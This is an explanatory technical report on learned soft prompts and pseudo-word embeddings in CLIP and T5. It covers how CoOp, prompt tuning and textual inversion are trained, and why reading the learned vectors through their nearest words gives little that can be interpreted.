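# Why optimised prompt embeddings cannot be read as words, and what text models with a decoder change

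## Tokens, embeddings, and text models with and without a decoder

A prompt is usually text that a person gives a language model or an image generator to tell it what to produce. A researcher can replace the words with a short list of vectors (fixed-length rows of numbers), measure how far the output is from the desired one, and adjust the vectors step by step with gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks. The model itself stays frozen, meaning that its own numbers do not change. Prompts learned this way often work better than hand-written ones, but people cannot read them directly. Attempts to turn the vectors back into language usually give gibberish or fluent text that misstates what the prompt does.

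This report focuses on two models, CLIP and T5. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns text into vectors but has no part that turns them back into text. Its text half later became part of the image generator Stable Diffusion. T5, which Google released in 2019, has a second half that turns vectors into text again. To see how far this second half could help us read optimised embeddings as words, we need to know how text gets into and out of each model.

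### From words to vectors

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase "a photo of a dog" to explain CLIP. A program called a tokenizer splits the phrase into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,152 entries. The tokenizer also adds start and end markers and pads the sequence to a fixed length of 77.

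Each number then selects one row of a large matrix called the embedding table, and that row is the token's embedding. In the base version of CLIP, a row has 512 numbers, so the table holds about 25 million, roughly two fifths of the text encoder's 63 million parameters. The lookup can be written as the product $pE$, where $E$ is the table and $p$ is a row vector with 49,152 entries, all 0 except for a 1 at the token's number. The lookup ignores context, so both occurrences of "a" in the phrase get the same vector. After the lookup, the input no longer has to be made of words. The later layers can process any vector of 512 numbers, and the table contains only 49,152 of the infinitely many possible ones.

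Those layers form a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its main operation is self-attention, which replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) write this as $y_i = \sum_j w_{i,j} x_j$ in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced T5. The network computes each weight $w_{i,j}$ from the vectors themselves. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, and the model repeats both steps in every layer (twelve times in base CLIP). The output is again one vector per position, and these vectors are called the encoder states. The two occurrences of "a" now have different vectors, because self-attention has mixed each with different neighbours.

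### CLIP: two encoders and a score

CLIP pairs this text encoder with an image encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two together (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) so that a picture and its own caption score high and mismatched pairs score low. Computing the score requires a single vector for the whole text, which CLIP takes from the end marker.

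The reason is the causal mask, a restriction on attention that sets $w_{i,j}$ to zero whenever $j$ comes after $i$. The state at "dog" can therefore depend on "a photo of a dog" but on nothing later in the sentence. The end marker is the first position whose state can depend on the entire text. CLIP normalises that state and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get the pooled embedding. The image encoder produces a vector of the same length for the picture, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

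To label a picture with CLIP, a user writes candidate captions, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the one with the highest score. The user supplies every word. CLIP has no component that outputs tokens, and it generates no text in training or ordinary use. Radford and colleagues kept the causal mask partly so that someone could add language modelling later, but they left that as future work.

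### T5: an encoder and a decoder

T5 takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. In an example from Raffel and colleagues, the input "translate English to German: That is good." should produce "Das ist gut." The first half of the process resembles CLIP's. A tokenizer with a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces splits the input, an embedding table supplies a vector for each piece, and an encoder turns the vectors into one state per position. Unlike CLIP's text encoder, T5's encoder has no causal mask, so every state can depend on the whole input, including later words.

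The decoder then produces the output one token at a time. At each step it attends to the tokens it has already generated and, through a separate attention layer, to all the encoder states. Its last layer outputs a vector, which the model compares with a stored vector for each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries to get a probability for each entry. Raffel and colleagues append the most probable token to the output and run the decoder again, until the decoder produces an end marker. T5 therefore uses its vocabulary both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into tokens, while CLIP only turns tokens into vectors.

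The original T5 uses the same table for both steps. According to Hugging Face's *t5 v1 1 xxl* model card, version 1.1 shares no parameters between the embedding and the output layer, so "dog" has one vector as input and an unrelated one as output. Google DeepMind's current family, described in *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025), again uses a single table, for the encoder's input, the decoder's input and the decoder's output. In the paper's test, this cut the parameter count by 10.5%, while the average score went from 47.8 to 47.7. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to read a learned input vector with the output layer.

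Decoder-only models, which include GPT-2 and most later chatbots, have one stack of layers instead of two. They take the input and the output so far as a single sequence and predict the next token. They normally apply the causal mask to the whole sequence, so the state at an input word depends only on that word and the ones before it.

Image generators complicate the picture, because many of them use T5 without its decoder. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, describe how the field moved from CLIP-style text encoders to T5 and, most recently, to decoder-only language models. Their own generator uses "the encoder part" of a T5Gemma model. Such a system can no more write a sentence than CLIP can. (Stable Diffusion does contain something called a decoder, but it turns compressed image codes into pixels.)

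### Hard prompts, soft prompts and pseudo-words

A hard prompt consists of real tokens, so one can write it down and paste it into another model, even one that accepts only text. It does not have to make sense. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that finds hard prompts for a given picture, and the results mix informative words such as "milkyway" and "campfire" with emojis and strings that are not words.

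A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors, each the size of a token embedding, used in place of words at the model's input. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) describe the standard version for T5 in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. The model embeds the $n$ tokens of the user's text as a matrix $X_e$ with $n$ rows, and the soft prompt is a matrix $P_e$ with $p$ rows of the same width. The stacked matrix $[P_e; X_e]$ goes through the encoder and decoder as any text would, and training changes only $P_e$. In the largest T5, each row has 4,096 numbers, so a five-row prompt has 20,480, compared with 11 billion parameters in the model. Zhou and colleagues do much the same with CLIP, putting learned vectors (sixteen by default) in front of the ordinary embedding of a class name such as "dog".

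Soft prompts transfer poorly between models. Wen and colleagues point out that another model may use embeddings of a different length, and even if the lengths match, the same numbers may not mean the same thing. Some papers call hard prompts discrete and soft prompts continuous.

A pseudo-word is a single learned vector that behaves grammatically like a word. Textual inversion, the method Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) present in *An Image is Worth One Word*, learns such a vector from three to five pictures of, for example, a particular teapot. The method reserves a placeholder string, $S_*$, and learns the vector that the embedding lookup should return for it. A user can then ask for "an oil painting of $S_*$" and get a painting of that teapot. The other words in the prompt keep their normal embeddings. Textual inversion is now closely associated with Stable Diffusion and so with CLIP,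 but the original experiments used an earlier image generator whose text encoder was BERT, which, like CLIP, has no decoder for writing text.

### Three places where a text embedding can live

Papers use "text embedding" for at least three things: the input vectors, the encoder states, and the pooled embedding. Whether one can read an embedding as words is a different question for each.

Input vectors are the easiest to compare with language because they occupy the same space as the rows of the embedding table. When the input is real text, each vector is a row of the table, so looking it up recovers the exact token. A soft prompt or pseudo-word lies in the same space but generally doesn't match any row. One can still find the closest row, which is why many attempts to read soft prompts start there. It is an open question whether the closest token has anything to do with what the vector does.

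Encoder states have no such table. In base CLIP, a state and a token embedding both have 512 numbers, but they lie in different spaces. Twelve layers of mixing separate them, and nothing in CLIP's training requires the state at "dog" to stay near the embedding of "dog". Each state can also carry information about more than one word. In T5, the state at "dog" changes if the sentence later mentions a beach. CLIP's causal mask prevents this, but its information tends to collect in states other than the word's own. In *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2023) made Stable Diffusion ignore the states of all the words in a caption and use only those of the start and end markers. Judging by their example images, the pictures did not get worse. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) gives a likely reason,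 which is that CLIP's training mostly rewards the quality of the end marker's vector and leaves the role of the other tokens implicit. Reading encoder states as words therefore requires either finding a text that would have produced the whole sequence or having a decoder that can generate text from it, which T5 has and CLIP lacks.

The pooled embedding is even further from the vocabulary. It is one vector for a whole text, in a space that CLIP uses to compare texts with images, and individual tokens have no entries there. One can only compare it with the pooled embeddings of other texts, so candidate wordings must come from a list of captions or a search through possible prompts. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, that a pooled text vector "retains only coarse-grained information",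 and they also give their generator the sequence of encoder states. The generator FLUX.1 takes its sequence of states from T5 and uses CLIP only for the pooled embedding, as described in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025).

Readers can easily mistake which of these a paper means. For example, Ding and colleagues show how to convert an image into a "prompt". They take the image's vector in CLIP's shared space and approximately undo the final matrix multiplication on the text side, which gives an estimate of the end marker's state. The result works as a prompt in the sense that Stable Diffusion can draw from it, but the method goes from a pooled embedding to encoder states without involving words at any point.

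Most learned prompts involve more than one of the three. Zhou and colleagues adjust input vectors but judge them by the pooled embedding that the encoder outputs. Gal and colleagues also adjust an input vector, and judge it by the picture that the image generator makes from the encoder's output. Neither training objective itself requires an input vector to resemble a word.

### Two senses of "interpret"

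Interpreting a learned prompt can mean finding words that could stand in for its vectors, or giving a faithful account of what the prompt does to the model. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) combines the two by looking for a textual interpretation of learned prompts that is "faithful to the problem they solve".

A string of half-words and emojis might reproduce a soft prompt's effect when typed in, but be meaningless to a reader. Conversely, "this prompt makes the model sort film reviews into positive and negative" could accurately describe what a soft prompt does, even if that sentence worked badly as a prompt.

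The word "faithful" comes from research on explaining neural networks. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their standard is more demanding than getting a learned prompt's effect right, because it concerns the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation that gets the effect right is already useful, and an experimenter can test it by running the model.

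Jacovi and Goldberg give an example that applies directly to decoders. If researchers attach a text generator to a model and train it on explanations that people wrote, they argue, its output will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful. Human judges cannot settle the matter, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any interpretation simplifies, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and it is more useful to ask how often it is wrong and on which inputs.

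## How prompts are learned in CLIP and in T5

Learning a prompt is an optimisation problem in which nearly everything is fixed. Let $P$ be the matrix of prompt vectors, $\theta$ the frozen model's own numbers, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired one. Given a set $D$ of training examples, each with an input $x$ and a desired output $y$, we want the prompt with the lowest average loss:

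$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(P, x, y;\theta)\big]$$

Gradient descent starts from some initial $P$ and repeatedly replaces it with $P - \eta\,\partial L/\partial P$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. To compute the gradient, the training program works backwards from the loss through the model, one layer at a time. Even when the model is frozen, the gradient passes through every layer between the loss and the prompt, and those layers determine which changes to $P$ affect the loss.

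Writing a prompt by hand is the same problem with the added constraint that every row of $P$ must be a row of the embedding table. Plain gradient descent can't satisfy this constraint, because a small step away from the embedding of "dog" almost never lands on another word's embedding. Soft prompts drop the constraint. Lester and colleagues describe the result as a fixed prompt of special tokens whose embeddings training can change. Dropping the constraint makes the problem much easier to solve, but removes the only link between $P$ and the vocabulary, unless the loss adds another.

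### T5: raising the probability of a label

Since T5's output is always text, a classification example consists of an input text and a label written out as text. For a yes-or-no question about a passage, the label might be "yes". The loss for one example is

$$L(P_e) = -\sum_{t} \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ [P_e; X_e]\big)$$

The sum runs over the label's tokens, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, and $[P_e; X_e]$ is the soft prompt stacked on the embedded input. This cross-entropy loss is 0 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches 0.

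The gradient starts at the decoder's output, where the error signal for each vocabulary entry is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if the entry is the correct token. The signal travels back through the decoder, through the attention layers that connect it to the encoder states, and through the encoder to $P_e$. Lester and colleagues put learned vectors only at the encoder's input, so a prompt can affect the answer in two ways. The decoder attends to the prompt's own encoder states, and the encoder's self-attention lets the prompt change the encoder states of the user's text.

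Any change to $P_e$ that makes the right label more probable counts as an improvement. The target text is the answer, and the training data need not contain a description of the task. If the rows of $P_e$ happened to match the words "answer the question", that match would not in itself lower the loss.

By default, Lester and colleagues used prompts of 100 rows, or 409,600 numbers in the largest T5. They trained each prompt for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 examples.

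*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* tested the method on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight English language-understanding tasks. With small models, prompt tuning did clearly worse than full tuning, which updates every parameter in the model. The gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion parameters, even against a stronger version of full tuning, trained on all eight tasks together. A prompt-tuned T5-Large also beat GPT-3, a model more than 220 times its size, which was given only a written prompt with a few examples.

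Most of the other choices mattered only in smaller models. Lester and colleagues tried prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 rows. Most model sizes needed more than one row to do well, and going beyond 20 added little, but the 11-billion-parameter model gave strong results with a single row. They also compared three starting points: random numbers, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the task's labels. Labels worked best and random numbers worst, but the differences disappeared at the largest size. The choice of pre-training task for T5 also stopped mattering at that size. The starting point matters when reading the prompt later, because a vector that starts at a word's embedding may end up near it only because training didn't move it far.

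Prompt tuning sometimes worked better on new material than full tuning did. A model trained on questions about Wikipedia articles scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks with prompt tuning and 54.3 with full tuning. This was prompt tuning's largest lead in six such tests. It was slightly ahead in three others and slightly behind in two.

### CoOp: separating classes of pictures

Zhou and colleagues called their method for CLIP Context Optimization, or CoOp. It replaces the "a photo of a" in front of a class name with $M$ learned vectors, so the prompt for class $i$ is

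$$t_i = [v_1][v_2]\cdots[v_M][\text{CLASS}_i]$$

In the standard version, all classes share the same $M$ vectors. The frozen text encoder $g$ turns each $t_i$ into a pooled embedding, and the frozen image encoder turns the picture $x$ into a vector $f$. With $K$ classes, CoOp converts the $K$ cosines into probabilities:

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(g(t_i), f)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(g(t_j), f)/\tau\big)}$$

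The number $\tau$, which CLIP learned in its own training, controls how strongly the highest cosine dominates. The loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct class. This is cross-entropy again, but over a list of classes instead of a vocabulary.

In CLIP, the error signal at the similarity score for class $i$ is $p(i \mid x)$, minus 1 if that class is correct. Training therefore moves the correct class closer to the picture and the other classes further away, especially those that CLIP currently rates as likely. The signal runs back from each class's end marker through the text encoder to $v_1, \dots, v_M$, where the contributions of all $K$ classes add up. It doesn't need to pass through the image encoder, because $f$ doesn't depend on the prompt.

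This loss depends only on the differences between the $K$ cosines. A phrase that describes the pictures perfectly but raises every cosine by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the loss. CLIP's causal mask also limits the learned vectors. They come before the class name, so the encoder states at their positions are identical for "cat" and "dog". The vectors can help distinguish the two classes only by changing what the encoder computes at the class name and the end marker.

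The standard prompt, which all classes share, has 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, or 8,192 numbers in total. Zhou and colleagues also tried separate vectors for each class, which takes about 8.2 million numbers for ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 classes. The shared prompt did better on average.

With 16 labelled pictures per category, CoOp raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 4.77 points, from 58.18% with the handwritten prompt "a photo of a" and the class name to 62.95%. Ordinary words could have supplied part of that gain, since a combination of many handwritten prompts reached 60.41%. The average gain across eleven datasets was around 15 points, and the gain on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, was over 45. CoOp did worse than the handwritten prompt on pictures of food, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to noisy training data.

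More vectors gave higher average accuracy on the datasets used for training, but four vectors generalised better than sixteen to most altered versions of ImageNet. Four vectors averaged 72.65% accuracy whether they started as random numbers or as "a photo of a".

CoOp's learned vectors closely fit the classes they were trained to separate and work less well on others, even when they start as "a photo of a", a phrase that suits almost any object. In a follow-up, *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the same team trained CoOp on some of the classes in each dataset and tested it on the rest. On the training classes it averaged 82.69%, against 69.34% for handwritten prompts. On new classes it fell to 63.22%, while the handwritten prompts reached 74.22%. The comparison somewhat favours the handwritten prompts, because their writers had tuned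 them with all the classes in view. Still, one would expect this result from a loss that rewards only telling particular classes apart.

### Textual inversion: reconstructing a few pictures

The image generator that Gal and colleagues used makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train such a generator, a program compresses a real picture into a code $z$, adds noise $\epsilon$, and adjusts a denoising network until it predicts that noise well. Textual inversion reuses the same loss but freezes the network and adjusts one embedding, $v$:

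$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\, t,\, c_\theta(y)\big)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the code with noise at level $t$, $\epsilon_\theta(\dots)$ is the network's prediction of the noise, and $c_\theta(y)$ is the text encoder's output for a caption $y$. The captions are randomly chosen neutral templates such as "A photo of $S_*$". The embedding of $S_*$ is $v$.

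The gradient runs from the predicted noise back through the denoising network and the text encoder to $v$. The only supervision is the three to five unlabelled pictures. The loss falls whenever $v$ helps the network reconstruct these pictures, so training pushes $v$ to encode details such as the colour pattern on a teapot, whether or not a word for them exists. Gal and colleagues started $v$ at the embedding of a rough description such as "cat" and trained it for 5,000 steps, which took about two hours.

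An older method, PALAVRA, gives some idea of how much the loss matters. It also learned pseudo-words for particular objects, but its loss only required distinguishing each object from others, as CoOp's does for classes. When Gal and colleagues generated pictures from PALAVRA's vectors, the pictures usually showed the requested beach or moon but reproduced the object badly. They suggest that a vector may be able to distinguish a mug by encoding only that it is black and white with marks like writing. The comparison is imperfect because they had to use different image generators for PALAVRA's vectors.

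"An Image is Worth One Word" measured likeness by using CLIP to compare generated pictures with the training pictures. Textual inversion scored about as well as real pictures of the object, although the paper cautions that CLIP's measure is not very sensitive to shape. Using two or three pseudo-words for one object did not really improve likeness and made it harder to place the object in new scenes. Human-written descriptions of up to 30 words did worse than the single learned vector, both in likeness and in placing the object in new scenes.

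That last result limits what a readable version of $v$ could achieve. The people who wrote the captions had seen four pictures of the object and were trying to describe it well enough for an artist to recreate it. If their captions failed with this generator, there may be no short, natural description that works as well as $v$.

### The missing term

None of these losses contains a term for readability. They do not measure how far the vectors are from real tokens, whether the nearest tokens would form a sentence, or whether anyone could describe the prompt correctly. A readable and an unreadable prompt that produce the same outputs get the same loss, and if the unreadable one has a slightly lower loss, training favours it. T5 is the only one of the three systems whose training target is text, but that text is the answer to the task, not an explanation of what the prompt means.

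Gal and colleagues also tried penalising the distance between $v$ and the embedding of the rough description. They found that vectors closer to real words were easier to use in new sentences but captured less of the object's detail. Work that aims at interpretability can also use a loss that doesn't favour real words. In *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add terms that control how the prompt vectors are spaced relative to one another. These terms may make training easier to analyse, but they don't pull any vector towards a word.

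### Results from 2025 and 2026

Plain prompt tuning is now mostly a baseline for newer methods. In *All You Need is One*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested it on six SuperGLUE tasks with T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters. Prompt tuning averaged 78.16, against 83.60 for full tuning. This fits the 2021 finding that prompt tuning matches full tuning only in much larger models, although more than half of the difference here comes from one sentence-completion task.

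Their own method reached 84.03 with one learned vector per layer. At each layer, it adds this vector to an average of the vectors the model is processing, so the prompt differs for every input. An older variant, P-Tuning v2, also puts learned vectors in every layer, and *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) says it performs comparably to full tuning for models from 330 million to 10 billion parameters. Both designs make the prompt harder to translate into words, because most of the learned vectors enter after the first layer, where the embedding table no longer applies.

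Prompt tuning has done worse on small decoder-only models. Liu and colleagues measured averages of 59.07 with Llama 3.2 and 58.74 with Qwen 2.5, though both models are larger than T5-Large. *MEPT* (2025) attributes Llama's low scores to its causal mask and pre-training, and reports that adding learned vectors to T5's decoder as well as its encoder made results much worse. The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in too many other ways for these comparisons to settle it.

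LoRA is the usual way to adapt language models today. It trains small matrices and adds them to the model's weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as standard and prompt tuning as niche. In *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025), which used 27 datasets and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, LoRA averaged 80.1 and prompt tuning 50.0.

The second number looks like the result of a failure of training rather than the limit of what a soft prompt can do. The scores that Belanec and colleagues list for the model before any training average about 56.6, so the learned prompts made it worse. They used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method, whereas Lester and colleagues used 0.3 with a different optimiser. Belanec and colleagues say that soft prompts would probably need more tuning for each dataset. The result does show that prompt tuning is fragile with generic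 settings.

*Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (Dimitrovski, Spasev and Kitanovski, 2025) compared CoOp with handwritten prompts on nine sets of satellite and aerial images. With 16 training images per class, CoOp was more accurate on all nine, averaging 85.5% against 61.1% for handwritten prompts. A newer method, PromptSRC, averaged 89.7%. It puts learned vectors into several layers of both encoders, and a penalty during training keeps CLIP's output close to what it would be without them. The penalty applies to the output, so the input vectors can still be unlike any word.

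CoOp also needs fewer learned numbers than it uses. In *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases*, Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2026) write the 16 × 512 prompt as a product $P = BA$, where $B$ is 16 × 4 and $A$ is 4 × 512, which cuts the count from 8,192 to 2,112. Averaged over seven datasets with their larger image encoder, accuracy rose from 68.22% to 70.07% with one picture per class, stayed about the same with four (75.27% and 75.32%), and fell slightly with sixteen, from 80.56% to 80.08%. An ordinary CoOp prompt of four vectors did nearly as well as the full one, so much of the reduction is possible without factorisation.

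The results barely changed when Tonoy and colleagues filled $B$ with random numbers and trained only $A$. All sixteen prompt vectors are then random mixtures of the same four learned vectors. Such a prompt classifies pictures about as well as one whose sixteen vectors were learned separately, yet it is hard to see how each of its positions could stand for its own word.

The table compares the three original methods, with their default settings.

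| | T5 prompt tuning | CoOp | Textual inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Raise the probability of the label's tokens | Raise the probability of the correct class, computed from image–text similarities | Reduce the error in predicting the noise added to a picture |
| Supervision | Input texts with labels written as text | 1 to 16 labelled pictures per class | 3 to 5 unlabelled pictures of one object or style |
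| Prompt length | 100 vectors (a single one is enough for good results in the largest model) | 16 vectors, followed by the class name | 1 vector, used inside a caption |
| Frozen | Encoder, decoder and embedding table | Both encoders and the embedding table | Text encoder, image generator and all other embeddings |
| Output | Text | A probability for each class | A picture |

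## Reading a learned prompt by its nearest words

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose row in the embedding table is closest, which turns the prompt into a string of text. This procedure, called nearest-word projection, uses only the embedding table, so one can apply it to CLIP as easily as to T5.

### Three measures of closeness

The result depends on what "closest" means, and the main papers use different definitions. For a learned vector $v$ and the embedding $e_w$ of a token $w$, Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity, Zhou and colleagues used Euclidean distance, and Khashabi and colleagues used the dot product:

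$$\cos(v, e_w) = \frac{v\cdot e_w}{\|v\|\,\|e_w\|}, \qquad \|v - e_w\|, \qquad v\cdot e_w$$

The nearest word to $v$ is the one with the highest cosine similarity, the smallest Euclidean distance or the highest dot product, depending on the measure. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors, while Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them. The dot product favours words whose embeddings point the same way as $v$, but also words whose embeddings are long.

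Suppose a vocabulary has three words, each embedding has two numbers, and training has produced $v = (4, 1)$. Each measure gives a different nearest word (in bold).

| Word's embedding | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | **1.00** | 3.30 | 3.4 |
| (4, 2) | 0.98 | **1.00** | 18 |
| (5, 6) | 0.81 | 5.10 | **26** |

The word at (0.8, 0.2) points in the same direction as $v$ but is one fifth as long, so it is the nearest word only by cosine similarity. The word at (4, 2) is the nearest by distance, at one unit away. The word at (5, 6) is furthest from $v$ in both distance and direction, but its vector is long enough to give it the highest dot product.

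The three measures are related by $\|v-e_w\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + \|e_w\|^2 - 2\,v\cdot e_w$. If every word's embedding had the same length, the measures would rank the words identically, so any disagreement between them comes from differences in embedding length.

With the dot product, a real word also need not be its own nearest word. In the example, the embedding (4, 2) has a dot product of 20 with itself but 32 with (5, 6), so the method would read the first word as the second. The dot product is still a natural choice for GPT-2, the model Khashabi and colleagues studied, because GPT-2 chooses its output words by the same operation on the same embedding table.

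### Nearest words in T5

Lester and colleagues looked up the five nearest tokens for each vector in their T5 prompts. The five were usually related. One vector's nearest tokens were "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and another's were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the embedding space did not produce such clusters, and Lester and colleagues took this as a sign that the prompts learn "word-like" representations.

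I think the clusters are weaker evidence than they seem.

Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so any vector that points roughly towards "technology" will also have "technologies" among its neighbours. Lester and colleagues tried three starting points, and two of them, common tokens and task labels, already point towards words before training. Comparing the trained vectors with those starting points would have been more informative than comparing them with random vectors.

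The labels give better evidence. When a vector started at the embedding of a label, that label was often still among its nearest neighbours after training, but this could be left over from the start. Labels also turned up in prompts that had started from random numbers, usually as neighbours of several vectors at once, so training must have moved those vectors towards the labels. Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt stores the permitted answers for reference. If so, a reader can learn from the nearest words that a task has the answers "yes" and "no", but not how to choose between them.

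Nearest words may also reveal a topic. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the nearest words often included "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about 20% of the questions are in a nature and science category. The prompt may be preparing the model for scientific text, although Lester and colleagues say that this needs more investigation. They don't report how often these words appeared or compare that with prompts for other tasks.

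Even with these hints, the prompts made little sense when read in order. In prompts of 100 vectors, several positions often had the same nearest words. Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have more vectors than it needs, or that it may be hard during training to assign a piece of information to one position. In either case, the order of the nearest words would not work like word order in a sentence.

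### Nearest words in CLIP

Zhou and colleagues published the single nearest token for each of CoOp's sixteen vectors on five datasets. A few of the tokens suit the task, but most do not. The prompt for recognising pet breeds includes "fluffy", "paw" and "snuggle", and the one for food includes "enjoyed". The pet prompt also includes "judge", "harlan" and "asteroid", and many of the tokens are word fragments such as "tosc".

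The distances do not help separate relevant words from noise. In the pet prompt, "asteroid" is closer to its vector (1.34) than "fluffy" is to its own (1.61). In the food prompt, "seminar" (0.527) is slightly closer than "enjoyed" (0.531). "Honey" appears in the published lists, but in the prompt for textures. With about eighty tokens to look through, a reader who already knows the tasks is likely to find a few that fit by chance.

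The nearest words were much more readable when Zhou and colleagues started the vectors at "a photo of a", because most of them were still those four words after training. But prompts that started from four random vectors reached the same average accuracy, so readable neighbours brought no measurable benefit. Zhou and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from the nearest words and warned that they may have little to do with a vector's meaning. They also speculated that the vectors might encode meanings that no word in the vocabulary has.

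### Did T5's decoder help?

In the published examples, T5's prompts look more readable than CLIP's. The decoder may be the reason, but any of three other differences between the two papers could also account for it. Lester and colleagues show five neighbours per vector, which makes clusters visible, while Zhou and colleagues show one. The T5 prompts started from labels and common words by default, and CoOp's prompts for CLIP started from random numbers. The measures of closeness also differ.

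The projection uses only the input embedding table, not the decoder. The decoder could still have made the prompts readable indirectly, because the training gradient passes through it and the training target is text, but it did not. In both models, a few of the nearest words are related to the task, but the sequence as a whole is unreadable.

*WARP* (2021) found much the same in a third kind of model, a masked language model, which learns by filling in blanks. When its prompts were trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, their nearest tokens were mostly word fragments and punctuation. The method also learns a vector for each possible answer. The nearest word to the vector for "contradiction" was "Unless", which seems apt, but the nearest to the vector for "neutral" was "gomery", which does not.

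### Do surviving words mean anything?

A vector may still project to the word it started from because the word is useful for the task, or because training had no reason to remove it. *WARP* offers some evidence for the second explanation. Its prompts for three other tasks, including detecting paraphrases and rating how similar two sentences are, started from the model trained on sentence inference, and their nearest words were much like those of the sentence-inference prompt. A reader would therefore learn more from these words about where the prompts came from than about what they do.

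In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to make a language model behave like a version of it that had received extra training by reinforcement learning, for example in mathematics. The vectors started at the embeddings of tokens sampled from the vocabulary. Across six models, between 84% and 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as their nearest word after training.

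The vectors had nevertheless moved a long way. In five of the six models, the median cosine similarity between a vector and its starting token was only 0.25 to 0.34. If training adds a change at right angles to the original embedding, that change must be about 3.2 times as long as the embedding to lower the cosine to 0.3. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a change in an arbitrary direction is nearly at right angles to most words, so it need not bring the vector close to any of them. The starting word can therefore remain the nearest even after a large change.

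The prompt worked mainly by making the model check its intermediate results, not through these leftover words. In a detailed study of one mathematics prompt, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the two models' next-token predictions using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The prompt closed 86.8% of the gap, whereas written instructions to check and verify closed at most 2.1%. The prompt raised the probability of tokens such as "But" and "Check" and lowered that of "So" and "Thus".

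*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. It trained prompts of one to three vectors for a model that takes pictures and text and writes out object locations. The vectors started at the embedding of a space character, and their nearest text tokens stayed close to that starting point. Yet replacing each vector with its nearest text token, or with its nearest image patch, kept most of the improvement.

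This is hard to reconcile with the paper's reason for starting from a space, which is that a space leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If the nearest token were always the space, replacing the learned prompt with it should lose the improvement. The successful replacements must therefore have involved other tokens or image patches. Even a replacement that works may not be a readable description.

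The nearest image patches showed the object only when the experimenters left its name out of the request, so that the learned vectors had to stand in for it. A search limited to words would have missed this difference.

*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) still describes nearest-word readings as often misleading and sometimes completely uninformative. It relies on work by Khashabi and colleagues, who trained prompts whose nearest words matched texts they had chosen.

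### Reading each vector as a mixture of words

A vector might carry the meaning of several words at once, so that no single word could describe it. *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?* (Ju, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore approximates a learned vector $v$ as $rE$, a weighted sum of the word embeddings in the table $E$. The row of weights $r$ replaces the single 1 that picks one row of $E$, and the words with the largest weights are the reading.

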